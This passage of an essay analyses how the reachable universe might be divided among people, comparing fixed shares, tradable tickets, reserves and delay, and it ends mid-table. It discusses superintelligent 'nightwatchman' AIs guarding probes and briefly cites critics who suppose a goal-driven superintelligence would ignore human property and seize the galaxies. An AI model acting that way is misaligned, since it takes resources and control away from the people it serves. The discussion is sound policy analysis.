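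The desire is still open-ended despite its diminishing returns, because the curve has no upper limit. A life a thousand times longer is worth 166 times as much. In Drexler's thousandfold expansion, someone who valued resources this way would need a 65% chance of success before trying to seize 90% of the total, compared with 56% for a person with linear utility and 92% for one with logarithmic utility, so they would be only a little easier to bargain with than the person with linear utility.

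Bostrom also tries a bounded curve, chosen to bend about as much as the unbounded one at the scale of 65 discounted years. If it applied to undiscounted years, it would reach 99% of its ceiling after about 1,150 years. The unbounded curve usually fits the survey data better, but the respondents were thinking of lives of ordinary length. The two curves lead to similar recommendations about when to launch superintelligence, but to opposite conclusions about whether someone who had already lived for 10,000 years would care about another million.

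Discounting makes a bigger difference than either curve. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 counts as about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much.

Some people think that a life is complete after about 70 years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it because people who hold it may be picturing a frail old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were even less willing to give up time. These patients wanted more life, but we can't infer from answers about months how they would value a billionth year.

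### Constant minds and growing minds

For a person who insists on constant improvement, extra resources add little time. In Yudkowsky's calculation, a mind that becomes ten times larger every 349 years exhausts the observable universe in 28,000 years. A thousand times more resources would allow three more tenfold steps, or about 1,050 more years.

| Resources | Years for a mind of constant size | Years for a mind that grows |
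|---|---|---|
| One star | 10³⁴ | 8,700 |
| One galaxy | 10⁴⁵ | 12,600 |
| A thousand galaxies | 10⁴⁸ | 13,600 |
| The affectable universe | 2 × 10⁵⁵ | 16,200 |

A galaxy has enough atoms for 42 tenfold steps from the size of a human brain, but its starlight can power only 36 of them at human speed. The growing mind therefore runs short of energy first, which makes its times about 2,100 years shorter than they would be if atoms were the limit. To grow further, it would have to think more slowly, burn its fuel faster than stars do, or use less energy per operation.

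A person with simple tastes can therefore be harder to bargain with than one who wants to keep growing into a god. If both care only about how long they live, the growing person would live about 8% longer with a thousand galaxies than with one, and so has little reason to fight for the extra galaxies. The person who wants to repeat the same pleasant year would live 1,000 times as long. The growing person is more dangerous only if they care about the total value of their years.

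This reverses the usual picture of who is greedy, but only for people who don't discount the future and face no lasting risk of death. With either a discount or a lasting risk, the constant person's best lifespan also grows only with the logarithm of their resources. At a 3% discount rate, a thousand times more resources would add about 460 years to an already comfortable life.

### The upper limit of value

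Sandberg and Manheim argue that no desire can be literally infinite in a finite universe. If the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the Milky Way. They imagine turning the galaxy's whole mass into people, each producing as much as the entire world economy does now. Even then, the annual return over those 100,000 years on everything humanity could invest today would be only about 0.1%. If each person somehow produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth a year, the return would be 0.3%.

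An economy that depends on matter cannot keep growing at any steady percentage rate indefinitely, because the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time.

Robin Hanson had told Yudkowsky that no known law limits the economic value of an atom. Sandberg and Manheim propose a limit, though an extremely high one. To value one outcome above another, a person has to be able to tell them apart, and a physical mind can distinguish only a finite number of states. They estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. The number of different states is 2 raised to that power, which is finite, so the best possible outcome is a finite number of steps above the worst.

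They apply the same reasoning to people who regard one thing as infinitely better than another. Suppose someone would never give up a year of life for any quantity of luxuries. If the universe has room for at most M luxuries, that person can value each luxury at 1 and each year at M + 1, and will always choose the year even though every number is finite. So the woman who calls her joys infinitely deeper than ours can't use infinity to override everyone else's claims.

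Sandberg and Manheim accept that their conclusion depends on current physics. Endless life might still be possible if the expansion of space stopped accelerating, but protons would also have to be stable, and the other processes that break up matter would have to stop.

A person whose desires are linear in resources could reach their maximum only by owning all 20 billion galaxies. A finite maximum therefore doesn't make someone satiable in the sense that matters for dividing space.

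## The case for fixing shares in advance

Nobody can tell today which people would come to want all 20 billion galaxies and which would be happy with one star. While this is unknown, people have little reason to hold out for terms that favour one kind of person, so they may accept a division now that would be impossible to negotiate later.

### Who pays when someone wants more

When shares are fixed, people whose wants grow bear the consequences themselves. Suppose two neighbours have five galaxies between them, and each gets a bounded utility of r / (r + k) from r galaxies, where k starts at one. Either can enlarge their mind in a way that raises their k to ten. The table gives each neighbour's satisfaction under a rule that divides the galaxies in proportion to k and under a fixed equal split.

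| Who enlarges their mind | Shares in proportion to k | Fixed equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71% and 71% | 71% and 71% |
| Only the first | 31% and 31% | 20% and 71% |
| Both | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |

Under the proportional rule, someone else's decision can reduce the second neighbour from 71% to 31%, while with fixed shares she stays at 71%.

Enlarging his mind would leave the neighbour less satisfied under either rule, so he would need some other reason to do it, such as curiosity or the hope of a much richer life. But if he only pretended to have done so, the proportional rule would give him about four and a half of the five galaxies and raise his satisfaction to 82%. Nobody could reliably check his claim, so the proportional rule would reward lying, whereas he would gain nothing from the lie if shares were fixed.

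### Ending the contest early

People also use up resources by competing for them. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In his model, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. People who were already nearly satisfied would spend far less, but anyone with linear desires would have reason to restart the contest whenever the rules allowed it.

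Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that if people can keep whatever they grab in space, they may race for it, burning the energy of whole stars to push their probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought isn't sure how much this would waste. If every galaxy already had an owner, nobody would gain by reaching it first.

The AI Futures Project also argues that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the years before superintelligence competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. An early agreement solves this problem only if the shares don't depend on position. If people expect the division to reflect how much wealth everyone has on a certain date, they have a reason to take reckless bets before that date and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their returns. Equal shares would remove that incentive.

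Someone with a fixed share can also plan how fast to grow. Under Yudkowsky's cube rule, a person who insisted on a 2% improvement every year would use up a galaxy's atoms after 14,700 years. If she knew she would never get another galaxy, she could settle for 0.03% a year and make the atoms last about a million years. But if her neighbours' growth could reduce her share, saving would be risky, and she might do better to use the matter before somebody else claimed it.

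Distance makes it hard for any authority to keep shares in line with desires. A mind growing at 2% a year could reach the mass of a star in about 11,000 years, long before news of its growth had crossed the Milky Way. Sending a question to the nearest large galaxy and getting a reply would take five million years. If shares are fixed in advance, no one needs to send messages to adjust them.

### Insurance behind a veil of ignorance

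In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or idea of a good life. People who divide space before anyone has an enhanced mind would share some of this ignorance. They would know how rich they were, but not what they would later want.

Dividing resources early insures people with satiable desires against losing a later contest. Suppose ten people, each with k (the amount that gives half of complete satisfaction) at one galaxy, can take two and a half galaxies each now or wait for a contest whose winner gets all 25. The certain share gives each of them 71% of complete satisfaction, while a one-in-ten chance of 25 galaxies gives an expected 9.6%. Someone with linear utility would value the two options equally unless the contest wasted resources, in which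 case they would also prefer the certain share.

Equal shares don't insure people against growth in their own desires. Suppose ten people each start with k at one star, and one of them will later have a k of ten galaxies. If each has two and a half galaxies, nine will be almost perfectly satisfied and the tenth will reach only 20%. Before they know whose desires will grow, they could all agree that those whose desires stay small will give 90% of their share to the one whose desires grow. The nine would each keep 25 billion stars and lose less than one part in ten billion of their satisfaction. The tenth would have almost 23 galaxies and reach 69%. Average satisfaction would rise from 92% to 97%, so everyone would have a good reason to agree in advance.

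This policy depends on fixed shares, since nobody can pledge a galaxy they don't own. But it fails if people can choose to make a claim. If the prospect of receiving galaxies led nine people in ten to enlarge their desires, only one in ten would be left to contribute. Each claimant's holding would rise from 2.5 to 2.75 galaxies, and their satisfaction from 20% to 22%.

Ordinary insurers face the same problem, and refuse to cover losses that customers cause on purpose. A policy on desires could cover a mind that somebody else built with large needs, or a person whose desires grew because of an accident, but exclude anyone who deliberately enlarged their own mind. It couldn't help if everyone's desires grew at once, just as an insurer whose customers all lived in one valley would go bankrupt if the valley flooded.

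Behind the veil, people also don't know what they are dividing. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an early division of space to the treaty in which Spain and Portugal partitioned the Americas. The two countries finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps of the land, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The essay argues that it is much too soon to divide even the solar system. It recommends first agreeing on a floor, a list of outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

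People could avoid some of these mistakes by fixing fractions instead of naming galaxies. One eight-billionth of whatever turns out to be reachable is an equal share whether there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars or 10²³, and however much territory aliens already hold. Fractions would not help anyone the negotiators failed to count. The people who lived in the Americas had no say in the treaty of 1494, and an agreement among humans now alive could leave later digital minds with nothing.

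### The tickets in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, applies the idea of early shares to the whole reachable universe. In its scenario, the United States and China slow the development of AI so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The team puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

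The plan for space is in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Readers responding to the Epilogue describe a scheme that gives everyone tickets to space resources. One reader puts the average holding at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. People can sell their tickets, including in exchange for property on Earth. Those who are rich when superintelligence arrives can therefore buy up other people's galaxies, and critics object that the Epilogue tolerates a permanent underclass that is poor only by comparison. Other options under discussion are giving 10% of resources to people who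 behaved altruistically and allotting resources in instalments. The Supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic.

Universal rights would limit what people could do with their galaxies. Slavery and torture would be illegal everywhere. The Supplement concedes that superintelligent AIs might have to think hard about what counts as slavery or torture, because nobody has a precise account of which experiences are bad for the mind that has them. A person who had outgrown two galaxies would have to buy a third, since neither prohibition would entitle them to one.

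### How the satisfied could sell to the ambitious

Trade lets people's holdings match their desires without an authority having to measure what they want. Suppose two neighbours each own 2.5 galaxies. One has a k of one star and is almost perfectly satisfied, while the other has a k of ten galaxies and is only 20% satisfied. If the first sells 2.4 galaxies to the second, the buyer's satisfaction rises to 33% and the seller still has ten billion stars. Having to pay also discourages people from exaggerating what they want.

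It is less obvious what the ambitious neighbour could offer in exchange, since a seller who has nearly everything they want has little use for money. The seller might accept land near Earth, or a promise to use part of the galaxy for a cause they care about. The buyer could also offer insurance by agreeing to return some of the stars if the seller's desires grow.

A lease may suit both sides better than a sale. Stars shine whether or not anyone uses the light, so an owner who doesn't need a distant galaxy for the next billion years could rent it out and lose little except energy that would have escaped into space anyway.

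Trade can only move galaxies from people who want them less to people who want them more. If almost everyone's desires grew a thousandfold, few people would sell and prices would be very high. The ambitious could then buy little beyond the shares they started with.

### Selling before knowing what one will want

The critic on LessWrong who argued that larger shares buy longer lives also objects to letting people sell their shares. The critic compares this to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, where the government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their shares cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy.

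Many Russians sold because they were poor, which the people in *AI 2040* would not be. According to *Introducing Plan A*, every citizen gets a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But they would have much less idea what they were selling than the Russians, who knew what a factory was, because a person with an ordinary mind can't easily judge what a galaxy would be worth to the being they might become.

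Even if no one deceives her, a seller can accept far too little for her share by overlooking a small chance that her desires will grow. Suppose a woman with k at one star sells one and a half of her two and a half galaxies. Judged by her present desires, she loses about six parts in a trillion of her satisfaction, so almost any price looks generous. But if there is a 1% chance that her k will one day rise to one galaxy, her expected loss is about 0.2%, which is more than 300 million times as large.

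Buyers might not be able to pay much. If everyone sold their whole share at once, the average price could not exceed the average person's wealth, about $60,000 today, unless buyers paid in instalments or with other galaxies. One reader of the Epilogue doubted there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Many people might therefore keep their shares because the offers were too low.

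The people who did sell might be the ones least able to judge an offer. *Dos Capital*, an essay on the prediction that AI will make inequality grow without limit, lists the prediction's hidden assumptions, including that humans will keep making sensible investment decisions when other minds greatly outmatch theirs. Sellers could get superintelligent advice too, but an adviser who knew a seller's present wishes perfectly might still be unable to tell her what she would want after a thousand years of enhancement.

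The LessWrong critic proposes making shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell their share, use it as collateral or lease it for a thousand years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic also points out that people can't sell themselves into slavery, even voluntarily, and argues that a share that determines how long someone can live deserves the same protection.

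A ban would prevent good bargains as well as bad ones. The ambitious neighbour would remain at 20% satisfaction, while the satisfied neighbour kept 2.4 galaxies that added practically nothing to their life. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. That would be better than leaving it idle, but it would not help the ambitious neighbour. A strict ban would also rule out mutual insurance, which pays out by transferring part of a share, leaving people no way to adapt a fixed division to their changing desires.

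A compromise would be to let people sell all but a small reserve. This would protect people whose desires grow a millionfold, but not people who become as large as Yudkowsky imagines. If a woman had to keep 1% of an equal share, she would always have about 2.5 billion stars. If her k later rose to a million stars, the reserve would still give her more than 99.9% of the possible value. If it rose to a galaxy, the reserve would give her only about 2%, compared with 71% if she had sold nothing.

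The waiting period in the Supplement would help only if people enhanced themselves before it ended. A right to buy back what they had sold would protect them for longer, but buyers would pay less for a galaxy they might lose and would hesitate to build anything permanent there.

### A guard on every probe

Shares have to be protected from theft whether or not they can be sold. On Earth, a government can punish a thief. But if someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and they may prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent theft rather than punish it afterwards.

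Its proposal develops a suggestion in the *AI 2040* Supplement. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a narrow set of rules. The name comes from Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage in the new colony and monitor heavy industry and the creation of other powerful AIs. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against racing and seizing other people's resources. The colonists would govern themselves in most other matters. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian for Earth, as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

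Nightwatchmen would stop a person who wanted more than their own galaxy from taking the next one. The person could still buy it, because nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts between distant owners. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on producing as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. If a local nightwatchman checked what each of them did, neither would have to trust the other.

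The system would have to be extremely reliable, and Forethought asks for 100% reliability. If there were a nightwatchman at each of 2 × 10²¹ stars, and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about two billion would fail. A single failure could be too many if physics allows vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One bug could affect every nightwatchman if they all had the same design, but using different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

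The surveillance would also be extensive and might have to cover every large industrial site in every star system. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

A bad code could last a very long time. Forethought wants people to be able to change the rules, for example by a vote of everyone, but a vote among distant galaxies would take millions of years. This delay would protect fixed shares from a temporary majority, but also from people with good reasons for a change, such as the descendants of someone who sold a galaxy for the price of a house.

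Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Owners would then be safe from thieves in other galaxies, but could no longer buy anything from those galaxies.

### Whether anyone would honour the claims

Some critics think that property rights in space would never take effect. Property depends on power, they argue, and a superintelligent AI would have more power than any government. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but the Spanish took it anyway. An AI with goals of its own would have no reason to give the galaxies to humans just because a database listed them as the owners. If there were several such AIs, they might respect one another's property but not humans', much as humans make contracts with each other but ignore the territory dogs mark.

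Even an AI that cared about people might disregard their property claims, because it might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. *Dos Capital* also says that predictions of permanent fortunes tacitly assume, among other things, that private property will stay protected "at unlimited scale."

A plan for dividing space is useful only if people can build AIs that do roughly what they intend. If they can, property rights are more likely to survive than the critics allow. Companies and governments would probably train the AIs to obey the law, and the people in charge would mostly be rich people who don't want to abolish ownership. A new order could then develop out of the old one, with many existing claims still in force. Nobody knows how likely this is, and *AI 2040* starts from a world in which it has gone well.

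The objection is more serious for shares based on people's wealth in 2040 than for equal shares, because a benevolent AI would have more reason to overturn them. If a few people had bought most of the galaxies for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a later government would be tempted to call the sale a swindle and cancel it. Fixed shares would also be easier for a willing ruler to uphold than shares that scale with desires. The ruler would only have to guard the boundaries and enforce the contracts, whereas with scaling shares they would also have to keep judging what everyone wanted and how much of it they should get.

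## The case for shares that change with people's desires

Anyone who divided space today would be guessing at the wants of minds that don't exist yet. The main argument for letting shares change is that nobody could correct a final division if the guess were wrong, while later generations could simply renew a provisional one if the guess were right.

A final division could get someone's share badly wrong. If a woman's k (the amount that half satisfies her) rises to a thousand galaxies, an equal share gives her about 0.24% of complete satisfaction for as long as she lives. Her neighbours may together hold billions of galaxies that add almost nothing to their lives, but she would have to wait for them to sell.

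People may also have to decide quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years and force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Governments would be dividing the galaxies while also coping with new weapons and deciding how to treat digital minds.

But waiting also has a drawback, because once the woman knows that she wants a thousand galaxies, she will argue for rules that favour her. A good design would use what people learn later without letting them rewrite the rules to suit themselves.

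There are three main designs. Shares could follow an index of each person's needs or capacities, a government could hand out space in instalments, or people could put off the whole decision.

### Ten people and a hundred units

Suppose ten people have 100 units of resources between them. Nine need 1 unit each and always will. The tenth also starts by needing 1 unit, but her needs double every round. A fixed share of 10 units is enough for three doublings, to 8. If the others keep only the 1 unit they each need, she gets the remaining 91, which is enough for six doublings, to 64. A seventh would take her needs to 128, more than the whole group has.

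If she gets nine times as much, she therefore gets three more doublings. Nothing is left for an accident, for a child, or for anyone else whose needs begin to grow. The table shows what happens if more people are like her.

| People whose needs double | Units for each of them | Doublings they can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 6 |
| 2 | 46 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 |

If everyone's needs double, scaling shares do no better than fixed ones, because nobody has anything to spare.

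The same arithmetic applies to the affectable universe. With the universe divided equally among 8.2 billion people, a person who took everyone else's share would gain only 33 doublings. If a mind doubles in size every 105 years, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, those doublings would allow about 3,500 more years of growth.

Scaling helps much more if her needs grow slowly or stop growing. If they rise by 1 unit a round instead of doubling, a fixed share is enough for nine rounds and 91 units are enough for ninety. If they jump once to 50 and stay there, a fixed share will only ever meet a fifth of them, while a scaling share meets them all with 41 units left over. The case for scaling shares is therefore strongest when someone's desires level off at a much higher level than anyone expected.

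### Shares that follow need or capacity

An index of need would divide resources so that everyone reaches the same level of satisfaction. With the bounded utility function r / (r + k), each person's share would be proportional to their k. An index of capacity would give more to people who can do more with resources, for example in proportion to the size of their minds. The two indexes can conflict, since a large, efficient mind may have great capacity but few unmet needs, while a badly designed mind may need a lot just to get by.

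A capacity index could be unstable because people can use their shares to build more capacity. Suppose a government repeatedly divides the same stock between two people in proportion to their capacity, and one starts with 10% more capacity than the other. If capacity is proportional to resources, she stays 10% ahead. If it rises as the cube of resources, which is how Yudkowsky assumed the value of a year might rise with the size of a mind, after four rounds her capacity is about 2,250 times his. If it rises as the square root, her lead after four rounds is only 0.6%. Nobody knows which relationship is closest to the truth, so we can't predict whether the index would even out small differences or turn them into a monopoly.

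A need index has to rely on reports that nobody can check. Suppose all ten people in the earlier example really need 1 unit, but nine claim to need 10. The honest person gets 1.1 units instead of the 10 that an equal split would give. If all ten exaggerate equally, they get equal shares again, and the reports contain no information.

Some people would be more tempted to lie than others, however. Someone with k at one star who already has an equal share could gain at most about four parts in a trillion of complete satisfaction, so a small fee or a tedious form would probably deter them. A person with linear desires gains from every extra galaxy, so they have no truthful finite answer to the question "How much do you need?" A need index therefore works best for people who would gain little from a larger share, and it can't assign a number to those who would press hardest for more.

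Officials could measure how much computing power, memory and energy people use instead of asking what they want. But people could inflate their use by filling their memories with junk or running their minds faster before an inspection. Even if the measurements were accurate, anyone who deliberately enlarged their mind would get a larger share, so the government would still have to decide whether to give people more because their tastes take more resources to satisfy.

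### Instalments and shells

The *AI 2040* supplement raises the idea of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. People could decide on each instalment with the knowledge they had by then. Dividing the first instalment equally would give each person about 24 billion stars. With k at one star, they would be within one part in 24 billion of complete satisfaction, so holding back the other 90% would barely reduce their satisfaction.

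The critic who wanted to ban the sale of shares suggests allocating space in stages, by distance, instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. If one round went badly, they could change the rules before the next.

This first allocation would be far smaller than a tenth of the universe. If the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars were spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, about 40 million would lie within 1,000 light years of us, or one for every 200 people. Even a two-hundredth of a star could run about 5 × 10²² human-sized minds by Arbital's estimate, so everyone would have enough. But the plan leaves undecided how to divide the rest, which is nearly all of the universe.

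The critic doesn't say when each shell would open, but the timing greatly affects how many galaxies settlers could reach. If a new shell opened every thousand years, the boundary would move outwards at the speed of light, and settlers would never have to wait for it. If each shell took an extra century, the delays would eventually put about 1% of the galaxies out of reach. If each took 10,000 years, more than nine-tenths would be out of reach.

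A reader objected that people could undermine the scheme by copying themselves. Suppose the government divides the second 10% tranche per person, and one person in a thousand has made a thousand copies by then. The copiers and their copies would make up half the population and collect half the tranche, or about 120 galaxies for each original copier. Everyone else would get half of what they expected.

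The critic replied that the rules could count all the copies as one person, and that forcing other offspring to share one's goals might violate the universal rights in *AI 2040*. Counting copies as one person works while they are still alike. After 10,000 years they may have no more in common than strangers, and it would be hard to justify giving each a thousandth of what a stranger gets. The government could instead give each family line one share and let its members divide it. That would remove the reward for copying, but each line's share would stay fixed however much its members came to want.

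Letting people vote on each shell wouldn't avoid the problem. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), if digital beings had voting rights, they would soon have almost all the votes, because they can reproduce so quickly.

Competitions would favour people who enhanced themselves early. Someone who spent the first tranche on a larger mind could win any auction, exam or debate that decided the second, and use the winnings to prepare for the third. The critic accepts that later rounds would need adjusting to keep them fair, and hopes for contests that also benefit the losers, but doesn't say how either would work. An equal division or a lottery would give clever people no advantage, but the shares wouldn't depend on what people want. Any rule that bases shares on desires has to rely on what people say, do or become, and an enhanced person could manipulate all of these.

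Another reader pointed out that some people may choose to stay unenhanced for a million years. They would lose every contest after the first round, so they would need a guaranteed share.

### Putting off the decision

*How to Make the Future Better* argues that people don't yet have the wisdom to decide how to use space resources. The open questions include whether everyone should get an equal share, and what future generations, past generations and digital people should get. They also include what to do about people who don't value owning distant stars, and how many star systems to leave as nature reserves. Forethought offers no good answers, and would like to delay both large-scale space settlement and the seizure of resources beyond Earth.

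The delay could take several legal forms. Countries could ban certain uses of space resources, or require international approval for them. They could agree on rules that apply only once some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A treaty could also include a clause that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks countries could adopt such a clause now without much opposition, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

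Forethought also recommends laws that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

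Expiry dates are harder to set for people who think at different speeds. A 20-year law would seem to last 20 million years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would track subjective time. But that mind would experience 19 years in ten minutes, and slower people couldn't renegotiate laws that often. Distance is also an obstacle, because within 20 years a government can send a question and get an answer only from places less than ten light years away.

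Somebody also has to decide what happens if people fail to renew the law. If the result is a free-for-all, the strongest party has a reason to block renewal. If the old division simply continues, the people it favours have a reason to block any change, and the division becomes permanent in practice.

The greatest danger is that somebody will seize resources rather than wait. Forethought calls the likely default "seizers keepers", because whoever took resources first would keep them indefinitely. A country or company that harnessed the Sun's whole output would have about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth, enough to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

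People who expand slightly more slowly because they are more careful need not lose nearly everything to faster rivals. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, describes two imaginary civilisations that start ten light years apart, one of which travels slower by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the slower one is only a hundredth of a light year behind. In an endless universe, the faster one would eventually surround it and take nearly everything, but the expansion of space stops both from spreading long before that. This is less reassuring if everyone starts from Earth, because a group that leaves a day before an equally fast one arrives first everywhere.

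An agreement to wait would therefore have to hold. The scenario in *AI 2040* relies on a similar agreement between the United States and China, which the AI Futures Project says delays superintelligence by ten years. *Introducing Plan A* expresses caution about making such a deal last much longer. It notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Forethought thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. It expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that widespread space settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

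If the agreement did hold, people could use the time to get much better advice. In *AI 2040*, superintelligent AIs help to work out what counts as torture or slavery. One reader asked why they wouldn't also solve most other important philosophical problems, given slightly more time. *Introducing Plan A* imagines superintelligences solving whatever philosophical problems can be solved, then helping to plan the future in space. It also says that if AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of building superintelligence safely, people should give them that time, since medicine would probably have cured ageing by then. People who waited could then still expect to be alive for the division.

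### What waiting costs

Ord calculates that the expansion of space puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe. An equal share would shrink by about 50 stars a year. The table applies Ord's estimates to a delay before anyone leaves.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Stars lost from an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 50 |
| 60 years | 180 | 3,000 |
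| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 5 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 50 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 190 billion |

The proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what people achieve in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. This holds for people with linear desires too. A century of thought would be worthwhile if it improved the outcome by one part in 50 million.

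Stars also burn fuel while people deliberate. If each star has a billion years of light left, as Arbital assumes, a year's delay wastes a billionth of it, five times the loss from expansion. But waiting a million years would waste only about 0.1%.

The estimate of lost galaxies assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. If dark energy is weakening, as the DESI survey and other data suggest, waiting may put fewer galaxies out of reach than Ord calculates. But if the weakening leads to a collapse, that would also limit how long we could wait. Peña, writing for the University of California, notes that the evidence for weakening still falls short of the five standard deviations that physicists require for a discovery.

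People could also send out probes first and decide who owns the galaxies later. The probes would hold each galaxy in trust until a message arrived with the owner's name. If people took a million years to decide, the expansion of space would stretch that delay, so most messages would arrive several million years after the probes, and about 0.02% of the galaxies would never get one. Each probe could carry a default rule for that case, such as treating the galaxy as common property. Sending probes first saves nearly all the territory, but it requires the kind of reliable guards that Forethought has proposed, and it gives up the option of leaving space untouched.

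Any system of scaling shares will eventually become physically impossible. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the Milky Way and its neighbours, a group of 55 galaxies, will be cut off from all the others. Nearby groups could exchange hundreds of questions and answers before then. Afterwards, no court could move resources between groups, and each person would have to live on whatever was within reach.

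### A floor and a reserve

A mixed rule would guarantee everyone a fixed minimum and keep the rest in reserve for people whose needs grow. The table shows the results of this rule for the ten people with 100 units, again assuming that one person's needs keep doubling and that she can draw on the whole reserve.

| Floor for each person | Reserve | Most she can have | Doublings she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
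| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| 7 | 30 | 37 | 5 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | 6 |
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 6 |

A reserve of a tenth gives her one more doubling and takes only 1 unit from each of the others. A floor of 4 gives her as many doublings as a floor of 1, so cutting the others to bare necessity would gain her nothing. But if two people's needs doubled, the same reserve would give each of them only 14 units, which is not enough for a fourth doubling.

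A reserve of 10% of the affectable universe would contain 2 billion galaxies and leave each person with about 2.2. If k rose to a hundred galaxies for one person in a thousand, and only those people drew on the reserve, each would get another 244 galaxies. They would reach 71% of complete satisfaction, compared with 2.4% from a fixed equal share. A person whose k stayed at one star would lose less than a trillionth of their satisfaction by contributing. If everyone drew on the reserve, though, each person would only get back the quarter of a galaxy they had contributed.

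A reserve attracts the same false claims and copies as a need index, but the floor limits the damage because nobody can lose more than their part of the reserve. The rules could discourage false claims by attaching a drawback to every claim, such as giving up all later claims or accepting only galaxies that nobody could reach for a billion years. People who were already nearly satisfied would then have little reason to claim more. Someone with a linear desire would still apply for as much as the rules allowed, so each claim would need a cap.

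The reserve would also tempt anyone who wanted to seize power, because it would contain billions of galaxies with no owner to defend them. Forethought's proposed guards could protect it from outsiders, but whoever could change the guards' instructions could take it. One safeguard would be to set a date when whatever remained would be returned to the original contributors in equal parts. The guards would then need no further instructions, but people whose desires grew after that date would get no help.

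### Bargains struck before the facts are known

People could also agree now on a division that depends on what they later discover. The computer engineer Wei Dai described such a bargain between Tom and Eve. Tom is a utilitarian who cares equally about all happy lives, however distant, while Eve cares mostly about her own near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computer operations or a number far too large to write out.

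Under the deal, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be the smaller one. If it is the larger one, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount on average, but he comes out ahead by his own values if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe. Since that universe has room for vastly more happy lives, Tom is glad to accept.

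The same logic could apply to the galaxies within reach. Ord's low and high estimates of the number of stars differ by a factor of 100. Suppose there are either 1 or 100 units of resources, with equal odds, to divide between a satiable group and a linear one, and the satiable group's k is 1 unit. Under the bargain, the satiable group gets everything if there is 1 unit, but only 9 units if there are 100.

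| Group and rule | Value with 1 unit | Value with 100 units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable, equal split | 33% | 98% | 66% |
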